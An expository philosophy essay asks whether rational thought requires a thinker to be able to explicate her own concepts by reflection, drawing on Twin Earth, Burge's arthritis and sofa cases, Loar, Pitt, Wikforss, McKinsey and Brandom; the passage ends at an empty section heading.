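# Whether rational thought requires a thinker to explicate her own thoughts

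## The question and the terms it needs

People can often think well about something without being able to explain their own idea of it. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's thinking can count as rational if she can't work out, just by reflecting, what her thoughts are about. The disagreement grew out of work by Hilary Putnam, Tyler Burge and others in the 1970s and 1980s on what gives thoughts their content.

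Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, points out that Isaac Newton had many thoughts about the limits of particular series while developing the calculus, and that they were often correct. The limit of a series is, roughly, the value that its running total approaches as one adds more terms, so the limit of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on is 1. But when Newton tried to explain what a limit is, his best efforts were confused, and nobody else at the time could have corrected him.

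More ordinary cases are easy to find. Greenberg also suggests that judges reasoned with the concept of expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) before most of them had encountered any economic theory. Such a judge might weigh precautions against their costs sensibly for thirty years and still be unable to give a law student a useful explanation of expected utility.

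Does that count against her rationality? It may seem that it must, at least a little, since she doesn't fully know what she is talking about. It may also seem that her judgments are what matter, and that they are fine. We need some terms to go further.

### Contents and concepts

The content of a thought is what the thought represents as being so. Someone who believes that water quenches thirst and someone who doubts it take different attitudes to the same content. Concepts are the components of contents. For example, the concept of water is a component of both the thought that water quenches thirst and the thought that water is wet.

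Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. Some think of them as word-like items in the mind. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on concepts, think of them as abilities, so that having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about them. The puzzle about the judge arises on either view, but the ability view makes it easier to see how she gets into her position, because being good at telling cats from non-cats doesn't obviously include being able to explain what makes something a cat.

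A first-order thought is about the world, such as the thought that water quenches thirst. A second-order thought is about one's own thoughts, such as the thought that one believes water quenches thirst. A lot of ordinary reasoning is entirely first-order. A thirsty woman who believes that water quenches thirst can go to the tap without thinking about her beliefs.

### Twin Earth

Internalism is the view that the content of a thought depends only on what is intrinsic to the thinker, which usually means her body or brain. Externalism, which Burge calls anti-individualism, is the view that content depends partly on her physical or social surroundings. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, frames the dispute in terms of supervenience, asking whether two thinkers alike in every intrinsic respect must also be alike in, say, thinking that water quenches thirst.

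Putnam's thought experiment is the best-known reason for answering no. In it, a distant planet called Twin Earth matches Earth in every detail except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes the same as H2O. Oscar lives on Earth, and his exact double, Twin Oscar, lives on Twin Earth. (Human bodies are mostly H2O, so the double can't be exact, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) treats this as an accident of the example, to be ignored.) Neither man knows any chemistry, and each says "water quenches thirst". The externalist's intuition is that Oscar is talking about H2O and Twin Oscar is talking about XYZ. If talking about different things means a difference in content, then the twins have different thoughts, even though they are the same inside.

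The same point can be made with an example from Earth. British and American English swap the words "chicory" and "endive", and the two salad greens look the same to an untrained eye. So a Briton and an American who both say that chicory is delicious could be alike in all relevant inner respects while praising different plants. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that social surroundings matter in a similar way, using the example of a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh.

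Not all philosophers accept externalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, an early critic, Eddy Zemach, complained that Putnam had simply stipulated what people meant by "water" before modern chemistry. In a 2009 survey that Gertler cites, only a bare majority of philosophers described themselves as externalists. Gertler also argues that the phrase "intrinsic to the thinker" is ambiguous in a way no definition can fix, so the distinction between internalism and externalism is less clear than the labels suggest.

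### Three things a thinker might know about her thought

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Skepticism* describes an example from Sanford Goldberg. Someone who knows nothing about baseball is watching her first game, and a companion tells her that it is the top of the ninth inning. Goldberg thinks that she gains knowledge from this, and that she must therefore understand the remark well enough to have the thought it expresses. If he's right, what might she know about that thought?

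She might know *that she is thinking it*. If someone asks what is on her mind, she can answer that she's thinking that it is the top of the ninth inning, and she'll be correct. This knowledge comes cheap. Kraay (2002), in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, discusses Burge's explanation of it, the "inclusion theory": her second-order judgment contains the very thought that it is about, so she can't make the judgment without thinking the thought. The same goes for Oscar. He doesn't need chemistry to know that he's thinking that water quenches thirst, because whatever gives his first-order thought its content gives the same content to his judgment about it. (Why this should count as *knowledge* is a further question. Parent (2024), in *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, lists several answers. Some philosophers appeal to the perfect reliability of such judgments, and others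 add that the thinker must be aware, on reflection, that her judgment verifies itself.)

She might know *whether one thought has the same content as another*. A minute later the stadium announcer mentions the first half of the ninth. She may have no idea whether she has just heard the same thing twice, even though she knows, in the minimal sense, what she is thinking each time. The standard test case for this sort of knowledge is slow switching, in which a person unknowingly moves between Earth and Twin Earth, staying long enough for her words to take on new contents.

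Or she might know *what the content amounts to*. That would mean knowing what an inning is, what makes part of one the "top", and so what has to be happening on the field for her thought to be true. She doesn't know this, and she can't work it out by reflection. She'd have to ask her companion.

To explicate a thought is to state correctly what its concepts apply to and what makes them apply. A thinker has explicatory access to her thought if she can explicate it by reflection alone. Reflection includes introspection and thinking through imaginary cases, but not looking things up or investigating her surroundings. The baseball novice knows what she is thinking but has no explicatory access to it.

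Some philosophers would resist this description of the novice. Abath (2020), in *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is*, quotes Kent Bach, who could make no sense of understanding a concept as something beyond possessing it. On Bach's view, it's natural to say that the novice lacks the concept of an inning and that her real thought is something vaguer, perhaps that the game has reached whatever stage people call "the top of the ninth". That seems fair to say of someone ten minutes into her first game. It's harder to say of Newton, who was getting correct results about limits, not just repeating a word he had picked up from someone else.

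Abath also observes a grammatical difference between these kinds of knowledge. Knowing that something is so doesn't come in degrees, and it sounds wrong to say that Alice knows in part that Martin Scorsese directed *Taxi Driver*. But someone can know in part what something is, as the novice may know in part what an inning is by the end of the game. So explicatory access probably comes in degrees, while the novice's knowledge that she is thinking about an inning was complete from the start.

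### How good does an explication have to be?

Who counts as having explicatory access depends on what explicating a concept requires. If it required a definition, with necessary and sufficient conditions for falling under the concept, almost nobody could explicate almost anything. Abath describes a near-consensus that most concepts don't have definitions, and even everyday ones like *game* and *paint* seem hard to define. But if "water is this stuff" were good enough, nearly everyone would pass. A sensible standard has to fall somewhere in between.

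If Oscar has to mention H2O to explicate his concept of water, then he can't do so by reflection, and externalism seems to rule out explicatory access more or less automatically. But he might be able to say something like "water is the liquid in our lakes and taps, and anything else with the same underlying nature". That is correct as far as it goes, and it explains why the concept applies where it does. Twin Oscar could use the same words about XYZ and be just as correct.

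According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jussi Haukioja defends a view that fits with this. He thinks that a thinker's dispositions to apply her concepts, which are internal to her, settle whether her surroundings help determine what her thoughts are about. She can have these dispositions without being able to describe them. Oscar might stop calling a sample "water" as soon as a chemist told him that it was XYZ, yet be unable to state the general rule when asked.

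Internalism doesn't guarantee explicatory access either. Even if content depended entirely on what goes on in a person's brain, she might be no better at describing those processes than at describing how she keeps her balance. Gertler (2015), in *Internalism, Externalism, and Accessibilism*, separates internalism from access by drawing on Richard Feldman and Earl Conee's observation about the debate over justified belief. Some people in that debate use "internalism" for the view that justification depends on factors within the thinker, and others use it for the view that justification is accessible to her. In the debate about content, internalism concerns what lies within the thinker. Yet many of the arguments on both sides are actually about access, which Gertler thinks is a mistake.

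### Rational, justified, true

"Rational" is a term for assessing how well thinkers form, keep and drop their thoughts in light of everything else they think, not for assessing individual beliefs.

Truth is easy to distinguish from rationality. A man whose reliable watch stopped an hour ago without his noticing may believe it's noon when it's one o'clock. His belief is false, but he has done nothing irrational. A gambler's hunch, on the other hand, can be true and still be irrational to believe.

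Justification is messier, because philosophers disagree about what it depends on. Some think that it can depend on facts the thinker knows nothing about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* gives the examples of whether a reliable process produced the belief and whether the belief is objectively likely to be true. Someone with this view could say that the man with the stopped watch has an unjustified belief, although his reasoning is as good as it was yesterday. (Confusingly, this view also goes by the name "externalism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* warns that philosophers of mind draw the line between internal and external completely differently. A person can be an externalist about content and an internalist about justification.)

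Bad logic may not make someone irrational. On Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye's theory of concepts, certain people believe simple contradictions and make simple invalid inferences. According to a summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sainsbury and Tye say these people can still be rational because they have good excuses of a familiar kind. Paul Boghossian thinks this judges such people too leniently.

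### The thesis and the requirement

The term "explicatory access" comes from Gertler's 2015 chapter in Goldberg's collection *Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Skepticism*. The collection's index lists the explicatory access thesis at pages 122 to 124 and its bearing on rationality at pages 124 to 127. These are separate topics, but they are easy to confuse.

The *explicatory access thesis* is the claim that a thinker can explicate the contents of her own thoughts by reflection alone. The *explicatory requirement* is the further claim that a thinker's thought is rational only if she can do this.

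One can consistently accept the thesis and reject the requirement. Even if anyone could explicate every concept she has, given time to reflect, that ability might contribute nothing to the rationality of her thinking. Presumably every strong chess player can name the pieces, but that isn't what makes her moves good. It's also consistent to accept the requirement and reject the thesis. A philosopher with very high standards could hold that rational thought requires explicatory access and that people often lack it, so that a good deal of thought that seems rational isn't.

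If the thesis were true of every possible thinker, all of them would have explicatory access, including the rational ones. That would not be enough to establish the requirement, which holds only if a thinker's rationality depends on her access.

The two claims do start to interact once one adds that ordinary people are often rational in using the concepts they have. If that's true, and the requirement is true as well, then ordinary people must be able to explicate those concepts. The argument also runs in the other direction: one clear case of rational thought without explicatory access would sink the requirement. Newton looks like such a case, since these three statements can't all be true:

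1. Newton's thinking about limits was rational.
2. Newton could not explicate the concept of a limit by reflection alone.
3. Thinking rationally with a concept requires being able to explicate it by reflection alone.

Someone who wants to keep the third statement can say that Newton's thinking was less rational than its results suggest. She can instead adopt a standard of explication low enough that his confused attempts meet it, or say that he was using a different concept, close to the modern one, that he *could* explicate.

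The baseball novice is a less direct test. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Goldberg concludes that cases like hers conflict with any internalist requirement that people be able to explicate the contents of their thoughts. But his argument is about what it takes to *have* a thought. If it works, it refutes the explicatory access thesis, because the novice has a thought that she can't explicate. It refutes the explicatory requirement only if she is also thinking rationally. She probably is, since it is reasonable to believe a companion who knows the game. But that is an extra premise, and a defender of the requirement could accept that she has the thought while denying that she is in any position to reason with it.

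## The view that a rational thinker can explicate her thoughts

Some doubt that the baseball novice can reason with her thought about the ninth inning. Plato's *Euthyphro* contains an early version of this worry. Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father for murder because he is sure that piety demands it. Socrates asks him what piety is and finds a problem with each of his answers. Near the end, Socrates remarks that Euthyphro would surely never have gone to court without a clear knowledge of piety. The remark is ironic, because Euthyphro is risking a great deal on an idea that he can't explain.

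The novice has the same problem on a smaller scale. She can repeat that it is the top of the ninth, but she can't infer that the home team has yet to bat that inning. If someone asked her whether the game might be about to end, she'd have to guess. One might conclude that a thinker who can't say what her concept applies to doesn't really control her reasoning with it.

Someone tempted by the explicatory requirement could defend it with two arguments from the debate over externalism, though most of the philosophers who supply the premises don't accept the conclusion.

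### The argument from perspective

1. The content of a thought has to explain how the thinker reasons and acts.
2. Only the way things seem to her can explain that.
3. So the content of her thought can't outrun the way things seem to her.
4. A rational thinker can spell out how things seem to her by reflection alone.
5. So a rational thinker can spell out the contents of her thoughts by reflection alone.

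The best support for the first three steps comes from Brian Loar's *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, which uses Saul Kripke's puzzle about Ignacy Paderewski, a concert pianist who was also prime minister of Poland. In the puzzle, a man has heard of the pianist and of the politician but doesn't realize they are the same person. When he thinks of the pianist, he judges that Paderewski plays well, and when he thinks of the politician, he judges that Paderewski does not. One of these judgments is false, but his logic is fine.

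Loar explains this with Frege's constraint, which says that something is the content of a judgment only if we can't make sense of a person judging both it and its negation, unless she somehow keeps the two judgments isolated from each other. We can easily make sense of the man who is confused about Paderewski. So his two thoughts must differ in content by more than a "not", even though they are about the same man and he would express them using the same name.

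Ordinary nouns can raise the same problem. Gabriel Segal restates Loar's argument about an English speaker who knows the word "arthritis", goes to France, and learns to use "arthrite" competently without realizing that the two words name the same disease. He could sincerely say that he has one but not the other. If the public meanings of the words fully determined what he thinks, he would be contradicting himself.

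Loar's solution was to give thoughts two kinds of content, as Pitt explains in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*. The public meanings of words determine a thought's *social content*, which we report when we say that someone believes that such-and-such. Its *psychological content* is how the thinker herself conceives of things, and this explains her reasoning.

Akeel Bilgrami wanted to avoid splitting content in two. In *Belief and Meaning* (1992), he accepted that a thinker's surroundings help determine her concepts, but only in ways that fit with her other beliefs. Åsa Wikforss, in *Semantic Externalism and Psychological Externalism*, cites both men to support an objection to Burge. The objection is that if a thinker's concept can differ from her own conception of what it applies to, we don't learn how she sees things by attributing the concept to her, and it is then hard to explain what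 she does.

The first three steps have able defenders. The fourth is much harder to defend, and Loar's own examples show why. Suppose Guido thinks that the woman across the room looks like Greta Garbo. For Loar, part of the content of this thought is the particular way Guido picks her out by sight. Guido is fully aware of this, but he can't put it into words. Loar says that someone could invent a word for such a way of seeing, but he doesn't find this interesting. Nor would it be an explication, because a new word for how the woman looks to Guido doesn't explain what his concept applies to or why.

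Loar also thinks that the way a person conceives of things in a thought consists partly in the thought's *conceptual role*, its connections with other thoughts, desires and perceptions. These connections influence her reasoning whether or not she can list them. The judge who weighs precautions sensibly relies on such connections. She can't spell them out, but they belong to her perspective in the sense that matters for explaining her rulings.

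Using Loar as support raises a further difficulty, because he accepts externalism about *reference*, which is what a person's concepts pick out in the world. An explication has to state correctly what a concept applies to, so a thinker might describe her psychological content flawlessly and still fail to explicate her concept.

Pitt is more optimistic about putting psychological content into words, and he thinks the two-content theory has absurd results. In his example, Paul believes that some of the "cats" in his neighborhood are really giant salamanders that mimic cats. He sees his neighbor's pet and mutters, "There's that cat again." His aunt reports that Paul believes there is a cat in the yard. Pitt argues that, on Loar's theory, a single belief of Paul's would be about both a feline mammal and a feline amphibian. Pitt thinks the belief has only the content Paul has in mind, and he sees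 no reason why a sentence couldn't state it.

But stating a content is easier than explicating it, as the baseball novice shows. Even if Pitt is right that words can always capture a thinker's perspective, premise 4 requires that she can find words that *explain* it.

### The argument from charity

In a footnote that Pitt quotes, Burge mentions that he used to believe a fortnight was ten days. A fortnight is fourteen days by definition, so if we take Burge at his word, he used to believe that fourteen days are ten days, which we wouldn't expect of a rational adult. According to the argument from charity, we shouldn't take him at his word.

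1. Someone who has the concept of a fortnight, and believes that a fortnight is ten days, believes something absurd.
2. We shouldn't attribute an absurd belief to a rational person if another interpretation makes better sense of her.
3. Another interpretation is available. She uses "fortnight" for a period of ten days, and what she believes about such periods is true.
4. The same goes for any rational person who seems to misapply a concept in a way that its definition rules out.
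5. So rational people don't misunderstand their own concepts.

Pitt traces this objection to Jerry Fodor, who raised it in 1982 against Burge's case of the patient with "arthritis" in his thigh.

Burge himself reinterprets people when their mistakes are bad enough. He considers a man who thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink. He says it would be misleading to report that this man thinks he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast. Wikforss objects that this applies charity selectively. If rationality requires us to reinterpret this man, why doesn't it require us to reinterpret everyone who makes a mistake about meaning?

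A natural reply is that it sounds right to say that Burge believed a fortnight was ten days, and it doesn't sound right to say that the man drinks orangutans. But Pitt argues that a belief report can sound entirely natural without being literally true. In his example, Marge declares that you can judge a diamond by how many faucets it has. It sounds fine to say that she believes this, but on reflection nobody thinks she believes diamonds have faucets, because she means "facets" and has the wrong word.

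That weakens one reason for resisting the argument, but premise 4 is still very strong. Donald Davidson imagines believing that only calcium deposits cause arthritis, while his friend Arthur knows this is false. As Wikforss reports in *Social Externalism and Non-Empirical Errors*, Davidson thinks that when both of them say "Carl has arthritis", they express somewhat different thoughts. Wikforss thinks this goes too far. People often disagree about the causes of diseases and the shapes of elm leaves. If every such disagreement meant that they had different concepts, they could hardly share any thoughts, and they wouldn't really be disagreeing.

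She proposes to sort mistakes differently. In her view, neither the patient who says that he has arthritis in his thigh nor the orangutan drinker has a concept that he only partly grasps. The patient uses the word "arthritis" correctly most of the time, so he has the ordinary concept. But she sees no reason to call his mistake *conceptual*. He is wrong about a disease, and doctors might one day discover that the disease affects more than joints. The orangutan drinker is so far from ordinary usage that he doesn't have the concept of an orangutan at all.

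This works better for diseases than for fortnights, since no discovery could show that a fortnight lasts ten days. Wikforss could say that the younger Burge misunderstood the word "fortnight" but had no false belief about any length of time. That seems plausible, but it depends on his concept being clearly different from the public one. He could have told anyone who asked that he meant ten days. Newton had no alternative meaning like this to offer when he had trouble explaining limits.

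Even if the argument succeeds and rational people never misunderstand their own concepts, that doesn't establish the explicatory requirement. A person can avoid all mistakes about a concept without being able to explain it, just as a native speaker can avoid grammatical mistakes without being able to state the rules. Charity could show at most that a rational thinker's explications, if she has any, won't be badly wrong.

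### Who believes the requirement?

It is hard to find anyone who asserts that a rational thinker can explicate her thoughts. Descartes seems a promising ancestor of the view, since he apparently believed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that he could know the contents of his thoughts while suspending all judgment about his surroundings. But this doesn't imply that his rationality depended on that knowledge. Wikforss describes a traditional view on which knowing the meaning of a term entails knowing necessary and sufficient conditions for applying it. Someone who held this about concepts, and thought that people could state the conditions by reflection, would come very close to holding that rational thinkers can explicate their thoughts.

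Recent internalists have mostly had this view attributed to them by others. Angelova-Elchinova (2023), in *Perfect Thinkers, Perfect Speakers and Internalism about Thought Content*, argues that Wikforss tacitly assumes that having a concept requires full mastery of it. On a strong reading of this assumption, everything about the concept must be accessible to the thinker. Angelova-Elchinova rejects this reading as uncharitable. Wikforss never explicitly appeals to privileged access, the special access people supposedly have to their own minds. The reading Angelova-Elchinova settles on requires only an infallible ability to apply the concept correctly, which the thinker might not even know she has.

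Angelova-Elchinova thinks that even this is too much to ask. Her counterexample is ten-year-old Martha, who swims with dolphins, knows a lot about them, and says they are her favorite fish. Surely Martha has the concept of a dolphin. Wikforss could agree, and say that Martha has made an ordinary factual mistake about dolphins. Either way, neither philosopher is claiming that Martha must be able to explicate the concept. (Wikforss called her 2015 contribution to the debate *The Insignificance of Transparency*.)

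*Thoughts Without Masters* (Greenberg 2000) makes the broader charge that most leading theories of mental content presuppose an "achievement view", on which having a thought that involves a concept means, roughly, having a disposition to satisfy some condition associated with the concept. Greenberg rejects this demand on the thinker. But a thinker could meet such a demand without explicating her thoughts, for example by being disposed to sort cats from dogs.

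Sydney Shoemaker comes close to the view that a rational thinker can explicate her thoughts. He argued that rational beings must be able to know what they believe, but knowing that one has a belief is different from explaining its concepts. According to Gertler, internalists can avoid the charge that they overestimate people's access to their thoughts by basing their case on something other than access. Philosophers seem to suspect one another of assuming that a rational thinker can explicate her thoughts more often than they defend the view themselves.

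### McKinsey's argument

Michael McKinsey is another natural suspect, because his best-known argument uses access to attack externalism. McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, calls knowledge *a priori* if a person can get it just by thinking, without investigating the world. He then considers three claims:

1. Oscar has a priori knowledge that he is thinking that water is wet.
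2. His having this thought necessarily depends on some further fact, E.
3. Nobody can know E without investigating the world.

E stands for whatever fact about Oscar's surroundings gives his thought its content, according to the externalist. E might be the fact that water exists, or the fact that Oscar has met other people who have the concept of water.

Whether the three claims conflict depends on what "depends" means. Oscar couldn't have existed without his mother, so in one sense his existence depends on hers. He can still know that he exists without being able to deduce from his armchair that she did. McKinsey accepts that the claims are consistent if claim 2 describes this kind of dependence. But every thought Oscar has depends on his mother in that way, including the thought that God exists, so externalism would be trivial. To be interesting, McKinsey says, externalism must mean that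 someone could *deduce* E from the fact that Oscar is thinking that water is wet, using only conceptual truths and logic. Then Oscar could deduce from his armchair, using what he knows about his own thought, that water or other people exist. Since he obviously can't, McKinsey concludes that externalism and privileged access are incompatible.

The first claim doesn't require explicatory access. Oscar only has to know *that* he is thinking that water is wet. McKinsey does require more than knowing that some mental or bodily episode is taking place. But knowing which thought he is having is enough, and the baseball novice knows that much about hers.

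The deduction is less clear. Someone with a poor understanding of a concept may not know what follows from her thinking with it. If the novice's thought about innings does imply that other people talk about innings, it might take a philosopher to draw that conclusion. McKinsey can reply that he means only what a person could do in principle. *Forms of Externalism and Privileged Access* (McKinsey 2002) defines privileged access as a *capacity* to come to know something a priori, so nobody has to have carried out the deduction. Even so, the deduction concerns what it takes to have the thought, and it needn't include a correct account of what "water" applies to.

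In Jessica Brown's version of the McKinsey argument, the thinker is supposed to lack an account of when one of her concepts applies. Noordhof says in *Outsmarting the McKinsey Brown Argument* that Brown needs people to be able to know a priori that they are agnostic about the conditions under which the concept applies. He thinks she hasn't shown this. If she's right, though, her argument works for people who can't explicate their concepts and can tell that they can't.

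By 2002 McKinsey had decided that externalism is true and that the general principle of privileged access is false. In his example, a new graduate student named Dave sees a man in old clothes sweeping the seminar room and remarks on how hard the janitor is working. The man is Larry, the department chairman. McKinsey tells a colleague that Dave thinks that Larry is a janitor, and this is true. But Dave can't know it a priori, because then he could know a priori that Larry exists. Dave's mistake is reasonable, and McKinsey's argument doesn't imply otherwise, because it is about what people can know and has no premise about what makes them rational.

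The same goes for a related argument of Bilgrami's, a trilemma meant to show that externalism like Burge's conflicts with privileged access. Andrés Balsera (2011), in *Un examen del trilema de Akeel Bilgrami desde el externismo social*, argues that Burge can answer it. If she's wrong, externalists have a problem with self-knowledge, but connecting that problem with rationality would take a further premise.

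### Brandom on doing and saying

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) might seem to contain the premise that a rational thinker can explicate her thoughts. Brandom thinks that having concepts means taking part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. A parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red doesn't have the concept, because it can't use the squawk as a reason for anything. A child who says "that's red" can go on to say that it is colored and that it isn't green. If concept users must be able to give reasons, perhaps they must also be able to explain their concepts.

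Brandom answers that people can make inferences before they can state them. A child can move from "it's red" to "it's colored" before she can say that if something is red, then it is colored. Once she has the word "if", she can state an inference that she was already making, and other people can challenge it. This is a gain, but her earlier inference wasn't irrational just because she couldn't yet state it.

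Brandom also thinks that people commit themselves to more than they realize. Someone who says that a coin is copper is committed to the claim that it melts at about 1,085 °C, even if she has never heard the figure. Other speakers keep track of such commitments, and they can describe her beliefs in her terms or in their own. Dave's friends might report, in his terms, that he thinks the man who is sweeping is a janitor. They might also report, in their own terms, that he thinks, *of* the department chairman, that he is a janitor. The first report explains why Dave said what he said, and the second identifies whom he was talking about. If both kinds of report are legitimate, premise 3 of the argument from perspective looks too strict, since a person's way of seeing things can explain her reasoning without determining everything she has said or thought.

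A thinker must still be able to give some reasons or draw some consequences from what she says. Otherwise she would be no better than the parrot. The baseball novice can at least say that her companion told her. How much more she would need is a matter of degree. She might meet Brandom's standard by the seventh game without being able to define an inning.

### The regress objection

Suppose someone explicates her concept of a fortnight as a period of fourteen days. She has used the concept of a day, and according to the explicatory requirement, her thinking with that concept is rational only if she can explicate it too. She might say that a day is the time the Earth takes to turn once relative to the Sun, but that relies on the concept of turning. She could go on without end, come back to a concept she has already used, or reach one she can't explicate.

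A regress can also start because an explication is itself a thought, so it would seem to need explicating if it is to be rational. Angelova-Elchinova makes a similar point when she calls the strong reading of concept mastery "regressive", because full understanding would require thoughts about thoughts. Brandom gives a parallel argument about rules. If using a word correctly always meant following an explicit rule, the speaker would need another rule for applying that one, and so on. He concludes that some correct use must consist in practice alone.

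One reply is that a rational thinker only has to be able to give the explications, whether or not she actually gives them. Someone who can count can name a larger number than any she's given, without first having counted forever. Similarly, a rational thinker could be ready to explicate any concept she's asked about, and stop when the questions stop.

This deals with the endless series of actual thoughts, but it is less successful with the concepts themselves. A person has a finite number of concepts, so if she can explicate every one, her explications must eventually go in a circle. Circular explanations can still be useful. Someone who is hazy about both *buying* and *selling* may understand each a little better after hearing how they are related. But under the requirement, a thinker's rationality *depends* on her ability to explicate. If she is rational in using "buy" only because she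 can explain it with "sell", and rational in using "sell" only because she can explain it with "buy", then she has no independent basis for using either word rationally.

The other reply is that some concepts are basic, so a thinker can use them rationally without explicating them. Loar's work suggests some candidates, though he doesn't offer them for this purpose. He thinks a word means "and" if it plays the right role in a person's inferences, whatever her surroundings are like. He also treats concepts based on perception, such as those of shapes she can recognize, as the foundation for her other concepts. The explication of "fortnight" might eventually end with concepts like these.

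Philosophers who agree that some concepts are basic may disagree about which ones. Pitt denies that concepts can incorporate perceptions. He once knew someone born without a sense of smell, and after many conversations he decided that her concept of smelling was the same as his. A defender of the requirement doesn't have to settle this, as long as explication can stop at some concepts.

The more serious problem is that this reply is incompatible with requiring explication for all rational thought. If a person can think rationally with "and" just by drawing the right inferences, then rational thinking with a concept doesn't always require an explication. The defender could limit the requirement to concepts that aren't basic, such as *inning* and *expected utility*. She would then need to explain why skillful use is enough for "and" but not for the judge's concept of expected utility. The arguments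 from perspective and charity don't explain this, because their premises apply equally to every concept.

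## Burge's view that one can think with concepts one cannot explicate

Tyler Burge thinks that most of us are in the judge's position with a great many of our concepts. In a later reflection on his 1979 paper, which Silva Filho quotes in *Entendimento incompleto e racionalidade*, Burge recalls finding, when he pressed himself, that he didn't fully understand many of the words and concepts he used. He came to see this as "part of the human condition, at least in complex societies".

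Burge says a person has *incomplete understanding* of a concept when she has the concept but is ignorant or mistaken about what it applies to. He thought philosophers habitually assumed that a person must fully understand a content before she can believe, doubt or fear it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* connects this criticism with his recurring complaint about theories that make thinking more intellectual than it is. On some of these theories, a person's beliefs are warranted only if she can articulate good grounds for them, a condition similar to the explicatory requirement.

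### The arthritis case

Burge's best-known example has three steps. In the first, a rational, intelligent man who speaks English competently has many ordinary beliefs about his arthritis. He correctly thinks that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it's better to have arthritis than liver cancer. Then his thigh starts to ache, and he tells his doctor he is afraid that the arthritis has spread there. The doctor says this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up his belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

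In the second step, Burge imagines the same man living the same life in a different community. He has the same body and pains, and he has heard and spoken the same words up to his visit to the doctor. But in this community, doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

In the third step, Burge says that the patient's double has no beliefs about arthritis. The word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis in his community, he has no other word that does, and it's hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which is true. Since the two men are the same on the inside, the difference between their beliefs must come from their social surroundings.

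That is an argument for externalism. Its relevance to explication depends mainly on the first step, in which a man has thoughts about arthritis without being able to say correctly what arthritis is. If someone had asked him the day before his appointment, he would presumably have described it as a painful disease of the joints and limbs, which is wrong because it is too broad.

The other two steps help to explain why the patient couldn't have corrected himself by thinking harder, and needed a doctor or a dictionary. His double would have reflected in exactly the same way and come up with the same description, which would have been *correct* in the double's community.

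Burge's patient could have avoided error by saying that arthritis is whatever disease doctors call "arthritis", and both he and his double would have been right. But this is a poor explication, because it doesn't explain why the concept applies to a swollen knuckle and not to an aching thigh. Oscar at least explained what makes something water when he described it as the liquid in our lakes, plus anything else with the same underlying nature.

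Burge describes the patient as rational without arguing that he is, and the description seems fair. The patient had never heard anything for or against using the word as he did, the pain in his thigh seemed roughly like the pain in his ankles, and he changed his mind as soon as he had a reason to. If this description is coherent, the case counts against both the explicatory requirement and the explicatory access thesis.

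### The sofa case

A defender of the requirement might weaken it so that a rational thinker must either explicate her concepts herself or defer to someone who can. The patient could then think rationally about arthritis because he leaves the explaining to doctors.

In *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind* (1986), Burge describes a man who learned the word "sofa" in the normal way and knows that people say sofas are furniture for sitting on, but begins to doubt it. As Segal (2006) recounts in *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*, the man hypothesizes that sofas are works of art or religious artifacts, and that people who say they are for sitting on are hiding this practice or are deluded about it. He admits that people have sat on some sofas, but thinks most sofas would collapse under any considerable weight.

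This man has a double, who lives in a world where the theory is true. The things there that look like sofas, which Burge calls "safos", are works of art or religious artifacts, and most of them would collapse. According to Burge, the double has true beliefs about safos, while the man has false beliefs about sofas.

The patient's mistake came from ignorance, and any dictionary could have corrected it. The sofa doubter, by contrast, already knows the dictionary definition and thinks it's wrong. He isn't relying on experts either, since he knows how furniture makers use the word and believes that they are deluded or lying. Greenberg adds that the case doesn't require other people to go on believing the standard view. If the doubter converted everyone he knows, they would all be wrong about sofas.

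This man can't explicate his concept, even though he could easily recite the correct explication, because he would present it as a popular error. When he says what he takes sofas to be, he gets it wrong, and further reflection won't fix that unless it leads him to go and look at some sofas. He could probably have explicated the concept before he came up with his theory, so if Burge is right, he still has the concept after losing the ability to explicate it.

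Whether he's rational depends on how he treats his theory. Greenberg says he could propose it as a hypothesis to test. If he visits a showroom, sits on twenty sofas, and abandons the theory when none of them breaks, he has dealt sensibly with a very strange idea. If he insisted instead that the showroom had reinforced its sofas to fool him, we'd start to worry about his rationality, but our worry would be about how he handles evidence.

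Nobody disputes that a rational person can doubt some necessary truths. Rattan (2010), in *Intellect and Concept*, gives the examples of doubting that water is H2O and doubting that whales are mammals. Doubts about what seems to be true by definition are more controversial, because a person who has them may seem to undermine her own grasp of the concept. (Burge also uses facts about what a rational person could doubt to tell one content from another.)

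Burge thinks he could construct a similar case for any substantive notion that applies to physical objects, events, stuffs or properties. Greenberg tries it with water. Someone who understands the concept perfectly well might come to suspect that water is two or more different substances. It would be strange to say that the meaning of her word changed when she formed this suspicion.

It isn't obvious whether the sofa doubter's understanding is incomplete. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as fully grasping the concept of a sofa but holding a nonstandard theory about sofas. Greenberg thinks a theory like the doubter's can make someone lose her full grasp of the concept, because she no longer finds it natural to infer that a sofa is for sitting on. The two accounts seem to use different standards for full grasp. On either standard, the doubter has the concept but would explicate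 it incorrectly.

### Concepts and conceptions

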